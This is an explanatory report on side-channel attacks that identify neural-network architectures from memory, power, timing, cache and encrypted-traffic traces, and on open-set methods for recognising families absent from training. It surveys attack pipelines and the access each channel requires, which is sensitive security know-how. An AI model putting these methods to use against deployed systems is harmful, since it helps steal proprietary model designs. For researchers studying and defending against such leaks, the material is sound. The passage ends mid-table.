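# Can side-channel classifiers identify neural-network families they were not trained on?

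## How a classifier identifies an architecture from side-channel traces

A neural network's architecture specifies the number and types of its layers, how they connect, and which functions are applied between them. Developers often keep the architecture confidential, partly because a good design is expensive to find and partly because an attacker who knows it can attack the model more effectively. Even if the code is secret, running the network can reveal information through its memory use, power draw, running time, and any traffic it exchanges with other machines. These by-products are called side channels when they reveal something about the computation, and one recorded series of side-channel measurements is a trace.

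*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) surveys side-channel attacks and sorts them by target: the network's architecture, the weights it learned in training, or its users' inputs. To identify the architecture, an attacker can record traces of many known networks and train a classifier to tell which of them a new trace resembles. *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Davinroy and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "fingerprinting" for attacks that learn enough about a confidential network to distinguish it among candidate architectures. The attacker has to draw up the list of candidates, and it may not include the victim model's architecture.

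### Architectures, families and variants

ResNet is a useful example because many studies of the attack include it. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced this family of networks, which consist mostly of convolutional layers that slide small filters across an image. The layers are grouped into blocks, and a "shortcut connection" carries each block's input past the block and adds it to the output. The variants differ in their blocks, but all start with the same convolution, go through four stages in which the image shrinks and the number of filters grows, and end with one layer that scores 1,000 possible labels.

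| Variant | Layers per block | Blocks in the four stages | Parameters | Multiply-adds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 11.7 million | 1.8 billion |
| ResNet-34 | 2 | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 21.8 million | 3.7 billion |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 25.6 million | 4.1 billion |

The number in each name is the number of layers with weights. ResNet-34, for example, has sixteen blocks of two layers, plus the first and last layers. The counts of parameters (the numbers that a network learns) and multiply-adds come from *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, which builds these models in PyTorch, a popular deep-learning library. ResNet-50 shrinks the image between stages in three blocks. PyTorch's code does this in each block's second layer, while the original design does it in the first, so the same name can refer to two slightly different computations.

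Family and size are separate properties of a network. ResNet-34 uses the same type of block as ResNet-18 but is much closer in size to ResNet-50. ResNet-152, the largest variant in the original paper, has about five times the parameters of the smallest. ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet with a modified block, is defined in the same PyTorch file as ResNet and is within about 2 per cent of ResNet-50 in parameters and 4 per cent in multiply-adds.

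Researchers define families differently, so ResNeXt-50 may count as a ResNet variant or as a family of its own. *DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices* (Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues, 2022) sorts image classifiers into eight families and separates ResNet from DenseNet, although both use shortcut connections. *Architectural Whispers* (Nazari, Fang and colleagues, 2024) also uses eight families and places Inception-ResNet, a hybrid, under Inception. Studies of network traffic use far broader groups. *FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) separates convolutional networks from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. *FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) adds transformers, the design behind today's language models, and places both ResNet and DenseNet in the convolutional family. Any claim that a classifier works on "unseen families"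 therefore depends on how the researchers defined a family. If a classifier was trained on ResNets but not on DenseNets, a DenseNet belongs to an unseen family under the labels of Patwari and colleagues but to a familiar one under those of *FLINT*.

### Why different architectures leave different traces

A network runs its layers in an order set by its design, and each layer requires a certain amount of arithmetic and memory. This produces a pattern over time in whatever the attacker can measure.

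Memory use is perhaps the most direct example. Patwari and colleagues worked on Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers for devices that run neural networks locally. The main processor and the graphics processor (GPU) on these boards share one memory, so the system's figure for total memory in use also reflects the weights and inputs that the GPU holds. They plotted this figure over the run of a program and found that the curves looked alike within a family and mostly differed between families, though DenseNet's curve resembled Inception's on one board and ResNet's on another. They rescaled every trace to run from 0 to 1, mainly to remove the memory that the operating system was already using. Rescaling also discards much of the information about a model's absolute size but keeps the shape of the curve, which presumably helps in recognising families because members of one family differ widely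 in size.

A chip's power draw rises and falls with the work it is doing. In *Energon* (2025), a study of transformers on GPUs, a small custom model drew about 6 watts while its encoder (the part that reads the input) ran and about 20 watts while its decoder (the part that produces the output) ran. Models with more encoder and decoder blocks drew more. The researchers held the GPU at 28°C for these measurements because a hot GPU draws extra power, which they would have wrongly attributed to the model.

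Running time depends in part on the amount of arithmetic. Kaiming He and colleagues report that their 34-layer network needs 3.6 billion multiply-adds per image, while VGG-19, an older and plainer design, needs 19.6 billion, so VGG-19 should take considerably longer on the same chip. An attacker can also time their own code instead of the victim's. Nazari and colleagues timed short loops of their own code while the victim model ran on the same processor. When the processor exceeds its power limit, it lowers its clock speed, which slows the attacker's loops too, by an amount that depends on how much power the victim draws. Below the limit, the loops take the same time whatever model is running.

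Federated learning adds a channel outside the machine. In this arrangement several devices train a shared model without pooling their data. A server sends out the current model, each device trains it for a while on local data and returns an update, and the server combines the updates and starts another round. Encryption hides the contents of the messages and leaves their size and timing visible. If a model has θ trainable parameters and each takes up four bytes, Shuvo and colleagues estimate in *FLARE*, the payload of one update is

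S ≈ 4θ bytes.

For the three ResNets above, that gives roughly 47, 87 and 102 megabytes. An observer who can add up the traffic of one round could easily tell ResNet-18 from ResNet-50, but ResNeXt-50, at about 100 megabytes, would be hard to tell from ResNet-50 by volume alone. In *FLINT*, Shuvo and colleagues make the general point that volume is a strong cue when update sizes are distinctive but becomes ambiguous when two families have similar parameter counts, as the compact models on phones and sensors typically do. The observer must then rely on timing. Each round has a burst of incoming data, a near-silence during local training and a burst of outgoing data. The length of the silence depends on how much computation training takes, which can differ between architectures of equal size.

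A trace also depends on the device and the training data, which makes some of the evidence hard to interpret. All the recurrent networks in *FLARE* were trained on sequences, such as motion-sensor readings, while the convolutional class included image networks such as ResNet-18 and DenseNet. Some of the difference in traffic between the two classes may therefore come from the data and model sizes rather than from recurrence or convolution itself. A classifier cannot separate these causes if they always occur together in its training set.

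### From known models to a classifier

The attack has an offline phase, in which the attacker prepares, and an online phase, in which the attacker observes the victim.

The attacker starts by listing models that the victim might be running, which public collections make easy. Patwari and colleagues took theirs from PyTorch's library of image classifiers, and Nazari and colleagues picked twenty models from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. The attacker then runs each model on hardware like the victim's, records traces and labels them. Patwari and colleagues collected 400 traces for each of their eight families, and Nazari and colleagues collected 200 for each of their twenty models. The label can name the exact model or only its family, and the same traces can be used for either.

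Raw traces differ in length and starting point, so they need preprocessing. Patwari and colleagues extracted eight seconds from the middle of each trace on their main board. *FLARE* split the traffic into windows of 250 to 300 seconds, assuming that an eavesdropper may tune in at any point in the training, and summarised each window with statistics such as packet rate. In *FLINT*, the attacker also has to work out which records belong to which device, because a phone's identifier on the radio link can change during a session.

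The classifiers are ordinary tools for time series or tables of statistics. Patwari and colleagues used a random forest, in which many decision trees vote. Nazari and colleagues used ROCKET, which passes the series through thousands of random filters and fits a simple classifier to the results. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) applies the same sequence of preprocessing, feature design and classification to encrypted traffic. In each case, the classifier learns which patterns went with which labels on the attacker's hardware. In the online phase, it compares the victim's trace with those patterns and returns a label, and no step involves a description of layers.

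Hong and colleagues observed a network's layers more directly. Deep-learning software calls a separate function for each type of layer, and a program that shares the processor's cache (its small, fast memory) with the victim can detect those calls. The attacker thus obtains a count and a sequence of layers. A classifier can still use these to identify the family, but they also carry information about networks from families it was not trained on.

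### What each channel requires

The access that an attacker needs differs a good deal from one channel to another.

| Channel | What the attacker records | What the attacker needs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| System counters | Total memory use, processor load and GPU load | A log-in or a program on the device, without administrator rights | Patwari and colleagues |
| GPU power sensor | Power readings from the GPU's own software | An ordinary user account | *Energon* |
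| Clock slowdown | Running time of the attacker's own code | A program on the same processor, though not the same core | Nazari and colleagues |
| Shared cache | Calls to the functions of the deep-learning library | A program on the same machine and the same shared library | Hong and colleagues |
| Probes | Power draw or electromagnetic emissions | Physical access to the hardware | Mohammadi and colleagues |
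| Wi-Fi traffic | Size, direction and timing of encrypted packets | A view of the link, for instance at the access point | Shuvo and colleagues, *FLARE* |
| 5G scheduling | Size and timing of the transmissions that the base station schedules | Radio equipment within range of the cell | Shuvo and colleagues, *FLINT* |

In their survey, Mohammadi and colleagues call an attack passive if the attacker only observes and active if the attacker interferes with the system to produce or amplify the leak. The studies use these terms more loosely. Nazari and colleagues, for example, describe their method as passive, but it works only after the attacker has pushed the processor to its power limit or lowered that limit, which would seem to make it active under the survey's definition.

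The table does not show that weaker forms of access make the offline phase harder, because that phase depends on recordings from hardware similar to the victim's. Someone with an account on the victim's machine can find out what hardware it is and buy the same, but someone listening to a radio link may have to guess. The *FLARE* experiments addressed this problem by using three quite different client machines: a Jetson board, a Windows laptop and a MacBook.

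### Four meanings of "unseen"

Every study tests its classifier on traces that were not in the training data, but studies differ in what else was new about those traces, so "unseen" can mean different things. Suppose an attacker has trained a classifier on recordings of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 from one model of Jetson board.

- A fresh recording of ResNet-50 on the same board is a new trace of a known model. A test that contains only such traces is a closed-world test.
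- A recording of ResNet-34 is a new variant of a known family, and calls for a held-out-variant test.
- A recording of MobileNet, with no MobileNet of any size in training, comes from a new family. Only a held-out-family test shows what the classifier does with it.
- A recording of ResNet-50 from another board, or from the same board while a second program is running, is a known model under new conditions.

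To identify a new recording, the classifier has to tolerate noise between runs. To identify ResNet-34 as a ResNet, it must have learned a feature that ResNets share and VGG lacks. It cannot label MobileNet correctly, because its training data contains no correct label for it. Changed conditions are a separate problem, because they can distort the trace of a model the classifier was trained on.

The literature has no standard terms for these cases, and "transferability" can refer to several of them. Patwari and colleagues define an attack as transferable if it can classify instances outside the attacker's training dataset with reasonable accuracy. Taken literally, this definition covers all four cases, including a new recording of a familiar model. Their experiment, however, tested only new variants of families the classifier had been trained on. They trained on ResNet-18, -50 and -152 and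 tested on ResNet-34 and -101, did the same for four other families, and left out the three families for which they had no second variant to test.

Nazari and colleagues run a similar test on models they call unseen, and conclude that their classifier is effective on "both known and unknown model families". But again, every family in the test had members in training. Some of the unseen models were not even new variants. The training and unseen sets both contain a ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt-Large (a more recent convolutional network), with different weights in each set. For a side channel that responds to the order and size of the layers, these are close to known models.

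The word "transferability" also causes confusion. In research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err, it means that an example built against one model also works against another. Patwari and colleagues use the word in this sense as well.

Other terms also need careful reading. Patwari and colleagues call an attack "portable" if the pipeline succeeds on a new platform, but they recorded new traces and trained a new classifier for each new board, so the portability test never applies a trained classifier to an unfamiliar device. They use "robustness" only for tests of the original classifier with background programs running or on modified models. In *FLARE*, "generalizes" refers to datasets and to methods of combining updates. Hong and colleagues state that their attack can "generalize to previously unknown teacher models", where a teacher is a trained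 network that others adapt to their own tasks. This claim is about new architectures, and the attack observes layers one by one.

### The closed-world assumption

Most of these designs make explicit assumptions about the victim. Patwari and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the type of device, that the device runs one network at a time with nothing in the background, and that the network belongs to one of the families in the attacker's list. Nazari and colleagues make nearly the same assumptions but allow the victim to be a fine-tuned derivative of a known family. The two federated-learning attacks that use Wi-Fi and 5G traffic also start from a closed world, but add an open-world test in which the classifier should reject traces that belong to none of the known classes.

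Assuming a closed world is defensible because training a new design from scratch is expensive and, as Patwari and colleagues point out, developers find it convenient to retrain a published architecture for their own purpose. An attacker who covers the popular families may well cover most victims.

The popular families change over time, though. All eight families in the 2022 study were convolutional image classifiers. Two years later, three of the eight families that Nazari and colleagues chose were transformers, which they believed nobody had fingerprinted before. By then, a device whose network the 2022 classifier could have identified might have been running a vision transformer instead, and none of the classifier's eight labels would have been right.

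## What a classifier can say about a family it was not trained on

A closed-set classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. For each trace it computes a score for every one of the K families in its training data. A neural network usually turns these scores, z₁ to z_K, into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

The classifier returns the family with the largest probability p_k. A random forest follows the same rule but gets its probabilities from the votes of its trees. Either way, the probabilities of the K known families add up to 1, so no probability is left for a family outside the list.

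Suppose the known families are ResNet, VGG and DenseNet, and the classifier gives a trace scores of 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so ResNet gets 54.6 / 58.3, or 0.94. The calculation would be the same if the trace came from a MobileNet, because the formula has no term for MobileNet. The 0.94 is the probability of ResNet assuming the victim belongs to one of the three families. Recording more traces from those families would not remove this assumption.

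Softmax also discards information about how well the trace fits any family. Its output depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −6, −9 and −10 give the same 0.94. A trace that strongly resembles ResNet can therefore get the same probability as one that resembles nothing in the training data but is closest to ResNet.

Other fields have the same problem. Zhang, Ardizzon and colleagues (2025) survey methods that recognise a radio transmitter by small flaws in its hardware, in *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting For Wireless Security*. They point out that a closed-set classifier labels an intruder's device as the legitimate device with the closest features, and so lets the intruder in. Most of the methods below come from such fields, so their results are only a rough guide to side-channel traces.

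### Four answers that remain possible

The label of the nearest known family can be informative even though it is wrong. If a classifier assigns MobileNet traces to ResNet because both networks consist mostly of convolutions, the attacker can correctly infer that the victim is mostly convolutional. But the nearest family can change with the device. On the memory curves of Patwari and colleagues, a classifier trained without DenseNet might well match it to Inception on one board and to ResNet on another. The attacker also cannot tell from the label alone whether the victim is a ResNet or ResNet is merely the closest match.

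A classifier with a rejection rule can return "unknown" instead of a family it was trained on. This doesn't identify the new family, but the attacker learns that their list of families is incomplete before preparing an attack against the wrong architecture. One way to build such a classifier is to train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each family. In *FLARE*, Shuvo and colleagues trained one to separate convolutional networks from the rest and another to do the same for recurrent networks, and both can return "no" for the same network.

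Predicting structural attributes, such as depth or layer types, does not require a fixed list of family names. Depth means the same thing in a ResNet and in a new design, so a model that estimates it could in principle be right about a network from a family it was not trained on. Hong and colleagues fed their layer counts into decision trees that named the network, the family or the variant, which again limited the answers to a fixed list. Reconstruction attacks, which a later section covers, build on such structural observations without naming the network.

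The last possibility is enrolment. Once a new family is public, the attacker can run it, record traces and add a label. They can retrain the whole classifier or use a method from the survey of radio fingerprinting, which keeps a database with a few feature vectors per class and looks for the closest entry. *LLMmap* (2024) uses such a database to identify language models from their answers to eight queries. It is not a side-channel attack, but the same design could work on traces. Its network learns to turn sets of answers from the same model into nearby vectors and sets from different models into distant ones. The attacker can then add a model by storing its vector, without retraining the network. *LLMmap* left each of 42 models out of training in turn and enrolled it this way. The average accuracy was 81 per cent, against 91 per cent for models that the network had been trained on.

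That is encouraging for the attacker, though most of the 42 had close relatives on the list. For example, when the researchers left out one version of Google's Gemma, five others stayed in training. In this report's terms, this is mostly a test on new variants. The results for two models without an obvious relative, DeciLM and InternLM, were 81 and 75 per cent, so relatives may not matter much, but two models are limited evidence.

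*Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026) gives some idea of how many recordings enrolment takes, based on attacks that recognise web pages in the traffic of the Tor anonymity network. With 70 training traces per page, the best attack detected 90 per cent of visits to the pages it monitored, at a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent. Using 200 traces raised the detection rate by only four percentage points. Results varied widely between pages. About 48 per cent of the pages reached a detection rate of 75 per cent with fewer than 20 traces, and six pages never reached it.

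An attacker may even be able to add a class to a classifier without recording traces of it. *STAR* (2025) trains on pairs of website descriptions and encrypted traffic, and can then match traffic to the description of a site for which it has no traces. An attacker could similarly predict some features of a neural network's trace from the published description of its architecture, including its parameter count and layer order, but would still have to add that architecture to the classifier's list of candidates.

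### Rejection with a confidence threshold

The simplest rejection rule compares the largest probability with a threshold η:

- if the largest p_k is at least η, return family k;
- otherwise, return "unknown".

The attacker has no traces from unknown families, so they usually set η using traces from known ones. In *FLINT*, Shuvo and colleagues chose a value at which the classifier accepted about 90 per cent of the validation traces from known families, but it also accepted most of the traces from unknown families.

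The threshold rule assumes that a classifier given an unfamiliar trace will spread its probability over several families, but the MobileNet trace in the example would pass a threshold of 0.9. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) say that the assumption holds for only a small fraction of unknown inputs. They describe thresholding as a way to reject uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes.

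A trace that falls between ResNet and DenseNet gets a low top probability, even if it comes from one of them. Because softmax puts no outer limit on the region it labels ResNet, a trace far beyond the ResNet examples, in the direction away from the other families, gets a high ResNet probability even though the training data contained nothing like it.

Huo (2025) points out in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* that thresholding also depends on how well the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. One common correction, temperature scaling, divides all scores by a constant before the softmax. Dividing by 2 would lower the 0.94 to 0.74. It would also lower the probabilities of genuine ResNet traces, so it helps only if those of traces from unknown families fall further.

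### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult designed OpenMax to measure how far an input lies from the training examples. It replaces the softmax step in a trained network and adds "unknown" as an extra class. The preparation uses only training examples that the network classifies correctly:

1. For each family, average the score vectors (the K scores before softmax) of its traces. The result is the family's mean activation vector.
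2. Measure the distance of each trace from its family's mean, and fit a Weibull distribution, a curve that statisticians use for extreme values, to the largest distances. The fitted curve F_k(d) estimates the probability that a trace at distance d is an outlier for family k.

A new trace then goes through three more steps:

3. Rank the families by score. For the family at rank i among the top α, compute the weight ω = 1 − ((α − i)/α) · F(d), where d is the trace's distance from that family's mean.
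4. Multiply each score by its weight, and add up everything this removes. The total is the score for "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to the K + 1 scores. Reject the trace if "unknown" wins or if the winner's probability is below a threshold.

(The algorithm as printed in the paper has e^(−…) in place of F in step 3, which would penalise near inputs instead of far ones. The accompanying text describes the version given here.)

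Suppose the scores are again 4, 1 and 0, α is 3, and the trace is so far from every mean that F is 0.95 for each family. The weights are then 0.37, 0.68 and 1, the revised scores are 1.47, 0.68 and 0, and the score for "unknown" is 2.85. After softmax, "unknown" has a probability of 0.70 and ResNet 0.18, so OpenMax rejects a trace that softmax alone assigned to ResNet with a probability of 0.94. If the trace were close to the ResNet mean, with F at 0.05 for that family, ResNet's probability would be 0.91.

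The method assumes that each class clusters around a single mean and that unknown inputs fall far from it. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that the second assumption fails for unknown classes that resemble known ones. They kept the threshold in step 5 because a network trained on some species of shark will probably mistake an unfamiliar species for one of them. A classifier trained on ResNet would presumably mistake ResNeXt for ResNet in the same way.

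In a test on 80,000 images, OpenMax handled 4.3 per cent more of them correctly than softmax with the best threshold. Of these images, 50,000 came from 1,000 known classes, 15,000 came from unknown classes and 15,000 were artificial images made to fool a network.

Side-channel classifiers fit the design less well. A random forest has no score vector of this kind. A family that runs from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 may form several clusters, and a single mean with a wide tail around it would then accept many traces from families outside the training set. The image network also produced 1,000 scores per input, and much of the evidence was in the pattern of scores across related classes, such as sharks and whales. A classifier trained on three or eight families has far fewer scores to compare.

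### Newer rejection methods

Later work has found OpenMax little or no better than simpler methods. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), including Boult, who co-developed OpenMax, write in *COSTARR* that in experiments it did little better than a good closed-set classifier. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *C²T-OpenMax*, compared it with a plain threshold on Wi-Fi devices recorded at various locations. The two methods were within 1.3 percentage points of each other in all eight location groups, and the threshold did better in five.

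Zhang, Yang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training examples used to compute each mean. Some are only narrowly classified correctly, and these shift the mean and stretch the tail. Their version builds the means and tails only from examples with a probability above 0.8, and adds a training penalty that pulls examples of the same class closer together. With 12 known and 7 unknown devices, accuracy rose from 83.6 to 95.9 per cent. Selecting examples without adding the penalty raised it to 90.7 per cent. This would be easy to try on side-channel traces, where background activity probably produces many such borderline examples.

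*COSTARR* addresses a different weakness: an unknown input can be very unusual in some features without affecting its score for a class. A network computes that score by multiplying each internal feature by a weight and adding up the products, and features that do not matter for the class get weights near zero. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare both the raw features and the weighted products with the class averages, and multiply the resulting similarity by the normalised score. On one set of unknown images chosen to avoid overlap with the known classes, this gave consistent but modest gains in accuracy over a plain threshold, from 0.675 to 0.693 with one network and from 0.744 to 0.788 with another.

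An attacker could try to detect unknown families by measuring each input's distance to the nearest known class. In *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026), a study of encrypted application traffic, this rule mistook 34 per cent of unknown flows for known ones, while a softmax threshold that accepted the same share of known flows mistook 61 per cent. *Open Horizons* (2025) found that the softmax threshold did better on images when the features were poor. It reports AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen known input as more familiar than a randomly chosen unknown one, so 50 per cent is chance. With features from a ResNet-50, the softmax threshold scored 60 per cent and two distance rules scored 48 and 53 per cent. The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of rule in this study, as all the rules scored between 84 and 88 per cent with features from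 CLIP, a network trained on images and captions.

It is less clear whether a more accurate closed-set classifier is also better at rejection. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) cites evidence that more accurate classifiers tend to be better at it. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* argues that, other things equal, training a classifier to push known classes apart makes rejection worse, because the known classes then cover more of the feature space and an unknown input is more likely to land near one of them. Both can be true, because richer features help with both tasks, while spreading the same features further apart may help only with telling known classes apart.

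### When family features should carry over

All four answers depend on what the classifier learned from its training families. Convolutional networks share operations, and their repeated blocks leave repeated patterns in memory use and power draw. If a classifier relies on those patterns, it should place an unfamiliar convolutional network near the familiar ones, and its estimate of the network's depth has a fair chance of being right. A transformer is harder for a classifier trained only on convolutional networks. Its attention layers, which relate every part of the input to every other part, have no counterpart in the training data, so the classifier's choice of nearest family may be close to arbitrary.

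The classifier may also have learned something that merely correlates with family in its training data. VGG-19 needs about eleven times as many multiply-adds as ResNet-18, so a classifier trained on those two could separate them by running time alone. It would then label any small network "ResNet". The software framework can cause the same problem. If the attacker ran all the transformers in one library and all the convolutional networks in another, the classifier could learn how each library loads a model and allocates memory, and it would then label a new family according to its library. Such shortcuts also make it harder to reject unknown families, because a new design of familiar size in a familiar library looks like a known one.

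Some preprocessing prevents a classifier from relying on absolute traffic volume, the most obvious shortcut. One of the three sub-classifiers in *FLINT* uses the shares of the traffic's variation that come from fast and slow changes, which would stay the same if every transmission doubled in size. This sub-classifier alone reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false identifications, with a maximum of 1) of 0.89 across the three known families, so telling them apart does not require absolute volume. The timing could still reflect the training data or the amount of computation rather than the design.

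An attacker or researcher can check whether a classifier relies on network size by testing it on one unfamiliar family at several sizes. If it labels the small members ResNet and the large ones VGG, it is probably sorting by size. To check whether it relies on the framework, they can run the same network in two libraries and see whether the label changes.

### The held-out-family test

With eight families, researchers train on seven, test on the eighth, and repeat until they have left out each family once. *Open-World Darknet Traffic Recognition Under Leave-One-Service-Out Evaluation* (2026) applies this scheme to services on anonymity networks. *Learning a Neural-network-based Representation for Open Set Recognition* (Hassen, 2018) applies a variation to malware, treating six randomly chosen families as known and the other three as unknown.

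For the test to be fair, every member of the held-out family must be removed from training, including hybrids. If ResNet is held out but Inception-ResNet stays in training under the Inception label, the classifier still trains on ResNet's shortcut connections. The held-out family also must not influence the choice of features or the rejection threshold. Bendale and Boult tuned their settings with a sample of unknown images, and a side-channel study could do the same with a second held-out family, leaving six for training. Hassen set the threshold without unknown examples by treating a small share of the training data, such as 1 per cent, as outliers.

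The test set also needs fresh traces from the known families, because otherwise a classifier that rejects everything would get a perfect score. Researchers should report results for each family separately, since an average over eight families could easily hide one that the classifier always accepts as known. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues raised the number of unknown Wi-Fi devices from one to seven, performance did not fall steadily, because some unknown devices resembled the known ones more closely than others did.

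### Which measure suits which answer

Ordinary accuracy is useless for the held-out family, because it is zero by construction. Each of the four answers needs its own measure.

| Answer | Suitable measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest known family | Share of traces assigned to a family that the researchers named beforehand as related; agreement across devices | Random choice among the known families |
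| "Unknown" | Unknown recall and false acceptance rate, with accuracy on known families | A classifier that never rejects |
| Structural attributes | Error in the number of layers; share of layer types correctly identified | Guessing the average of the training networks |
| New label after enrolment | Accuracy on the new family for each number of enrolled traces; accuracy on the old families afterwards | A classifier trained on all the families from the start |

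Unknown recall is the share of traces from unknown families that the classifier rejects, and the false acceptance rate is the share that it assigns to a known family. The two add up to 1. If a classifier rejects 30 of 100 unknown traces, its unknown recall is 0.30 and its false acceptance rate is 0.70. Neither figure means much without the share of known traces that the classifier also rejects, because a stricter threshold improves both figures but rejects more traces from known families such as ResNet.

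AUROC summarises this trade-off over all thresholds but does not measure whether accepted traces get the right label. The open-set classification rate (OSCR) does, by plotting the share of known traces that the classifier both accepts and labels correctly against the false acceptance rate. But an attacker has to choose one threshold, so a study should also report results at a threshold fixed before the test.

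Open-set accuracy, the share of all traces handled correctly, is the easiest figure to misread because it depends on the test's mix of known and unknown traces, which may differ from the mix among real victims. The location experiments in *C²T-OpenMax* had 15 known devices and 4 unknown ones. If every device contributed the same number of traces, a system that recognised all the known devices and never rejected anything would score 79 per cent, with an unknown recall of zero.

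## Experiments with new variants of known families

Three studies, published in 2021, 2022 and 2024, tested side-channel classifiers on new variants of families in the training data and reported accuracies from 42 to about 96 per cent. The researchers split training and test models differently, so the figures are hard to compare without checking the lists of models. Closed-world results provide a baseline.

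### Closed-world baselines

Hong and colleagues observed 13 convolutional networks from five families through the processor's cache, 50 times each, and trained decision trees on the layer counts. The best tree identified all 13 networks correctly. Over five rounds, each testing on a different fifth of the data, accuracy averaged 90.5 per cent for the exact network and 99.4 per cent for the family. Family accuracy is probably higher because a tree that confuses ResNet-101 with ResNet-152 still gets the family right. The families also differ a good deal in their layer counts. For example, VGG-19 has 16 convolutional layers and ResNet-50 has 53. The attack miscounted only two or three of ResNet-50's 173 operations on average.

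*Enabling DVFS Side-Channel Attacks for Neural Network Fingerprinting in Edge Inference Services* (Malan, Peluso and colleagues, 2023) identifies networks from the processor's clock frequency, which the operating system raises under heavy load and which ordinary users can read. Any network that runs continuously pushes the frequency to its maximum, so the attack spaces out its queries. The frequency then depends on how long each query takes and how heavily it loads the processor. The classifier identified the correct network from a pool of seven MobileNets and five EfficientNets, a later family of compact image networks, in 98.7 per cent of cases on one ARM processor and 92.4 per cent on another.

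We cannot predict from these figures how a classifier would label a thirteenth network. EfficientNet-lite0 takes 21.6 milliseconds per query on the first processor, which is closer to MobileNet-V2 (23.4) than to the next EfficientNet (32.3). But its processor load is 90.7 per cent, which is closer to the next EfficientNet (92.4) than to MobileNet-V2 (96.2). A classifier trained without EfficientNet-lite0 could put it in either family, depending on whether the classifier had learned to rely on query time or processor load.

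*InferNet* (Anwar, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) has the largest pool of models. Its stated total is 90 models in 21 families, including language models, but about two dozen models appear twice, once in PyTorch and once in TensorFlow, another deep-learning library. The attack uses an Nvidia profiling tool that lists the functions a program ran on the GPU and how long each took. On the 60 PyTorch models, a random forest identified the exact model every time.

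Anwar and colleagues did not hold out any variant or family. They recorded 20 profiles of each model on each GPU and used three-quarters of every model's profiles for training and the rest for testing, so every model was in both sets. In further tests they replaced the last layer of each victim or set half of its weights to zero, but the underlying architectures were still those in the training data. For future architectures they propose enrolment, which takes little more than a minute because most of their classifiers need only one profile of the new model. One is enough because repeated runs of a model produce nearly identical profiles. This also makes the 100 per cent result less surprising, since each test profile was nearly a copy of one in the training data.

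This classifier's performance on a new variant is hard to predict. The functions a GPU runs depend on the type and size of each layer, so two members of one family can run different ones. GoogLeNet, the first Inception network, spent about a third of its GPU time on one method of computing convolutions, while Inception-v3 spent 39 per cent on another, based on Fourier transforms. Such differences help the classifier separate two variants it knows, but they could easily prevent it from recognising a new one as a member of the same family. Anwar and colleagues could test this with the eleven EfficientNets and eight VGGs in their PyTorch collection.

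### One training model per family

In *Deep Neural Exposure*, Arefin and Serwadda (2021) imagine a customer who buys a program, cannot read its code, and wants to know which network it contains. The customer runs the program on their own desktop computer and records the GPU's power draw. For the experiments, the researchers took six power readings from an Nvidia RTX 2060 card 100 times a second. They reduced the readings for each input image to summary statistics, such as variance and energy, and trained a random forest on these.

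The first experiment was a closed-world test with one model from each of ten convolutional architectures. The random forest was right in 83 per cent of cases when the networks processed 100 assorted images, and in 74 per cent when they processed only cats and dogs. Guessing would be right in 10 per cent. Arefin and Serwadda suspect that varied images produce more varied power patterns, which would help an attacker who chooses the inputs.

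In the second experiment, the victim is a company that has modified a well-known design and kept the result secret. The attacker can train only on the original designs. Seven of the ten architectures had published variants, so Arefin and Serwadda trained on one model of each and tested on 32 variants. Accuracy was 42 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for random guessing among the seven families.

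The list of 32 appears to include the seven training models. DenseNet-121, DPN-131, Inception-v4, NASNet-Large, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 are on both lists. The parameter count given for the SqueezeNet in training matches SqueezeNet 1.0, which is also among the 32. If every model contributed the same number of traces, we can estimate the accuracy on the other 25:

- 42 per cent of 32 models is 13.4 models' worth of correct answers.
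- If the classifier recognised the seven training models at the closed-world rate of 83 per cent, they account for 5.8 of these.
- That leaves 7.6 out of 25, or about 31 per cent.

If it recognised the seven training models every time, the figure for the others falls to 26 per cent.

Eight of the 32 variants are VGGs, as are seven of the 25 that were new. A classifier that labelled every model a VGG would score 25 per cent on the full list and 28 per cent on the new models, about the same as the estimate above. That estimate is higher than the 14 per cent expected from random guessing, so the real classifier may have learned something that carries over to new variants, or it may just have favoured the most common families. Arefin and Serwadda give only the overall accuracy for this experiment, which is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

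The published table of recognition rates for all 32 variants comes from a third experiment, in which the attacker trains on all 32. Overall accuracy was 64 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for guessing. The rates for single models ranged from 24 per cent for an early Inception network to 100 per cent for DenseNet-121 and four others. So even with the exact victim in the training data, the attacker often failed to identify it from these power readings. Some of the errors in the second experiment must come from this noise rather than from the novelty of the variants.

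Another likely cause is that each family had only one training model. The seven models range from 1.2 million parameters for SqueezeNet to 138 million for VGG-11, with ResNet-18 at 11.5 million and Inception-v4 at 43 million. A classifier trained on one ResNet cannot learn which features of that network's power draw are common to ResNets and which are common to networks of its size. ResNet-152 is closer in size to Inception-v4 than to ResNet-18, the only ResNet in the training data. The statistics also kept the absolute level of the power readings, which made size an easy cue to learn.

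### Variants between the training sizes

Patwari and colleagues trained on two or three sizes of a family where they could.

| Family | In training | New variants in the test |
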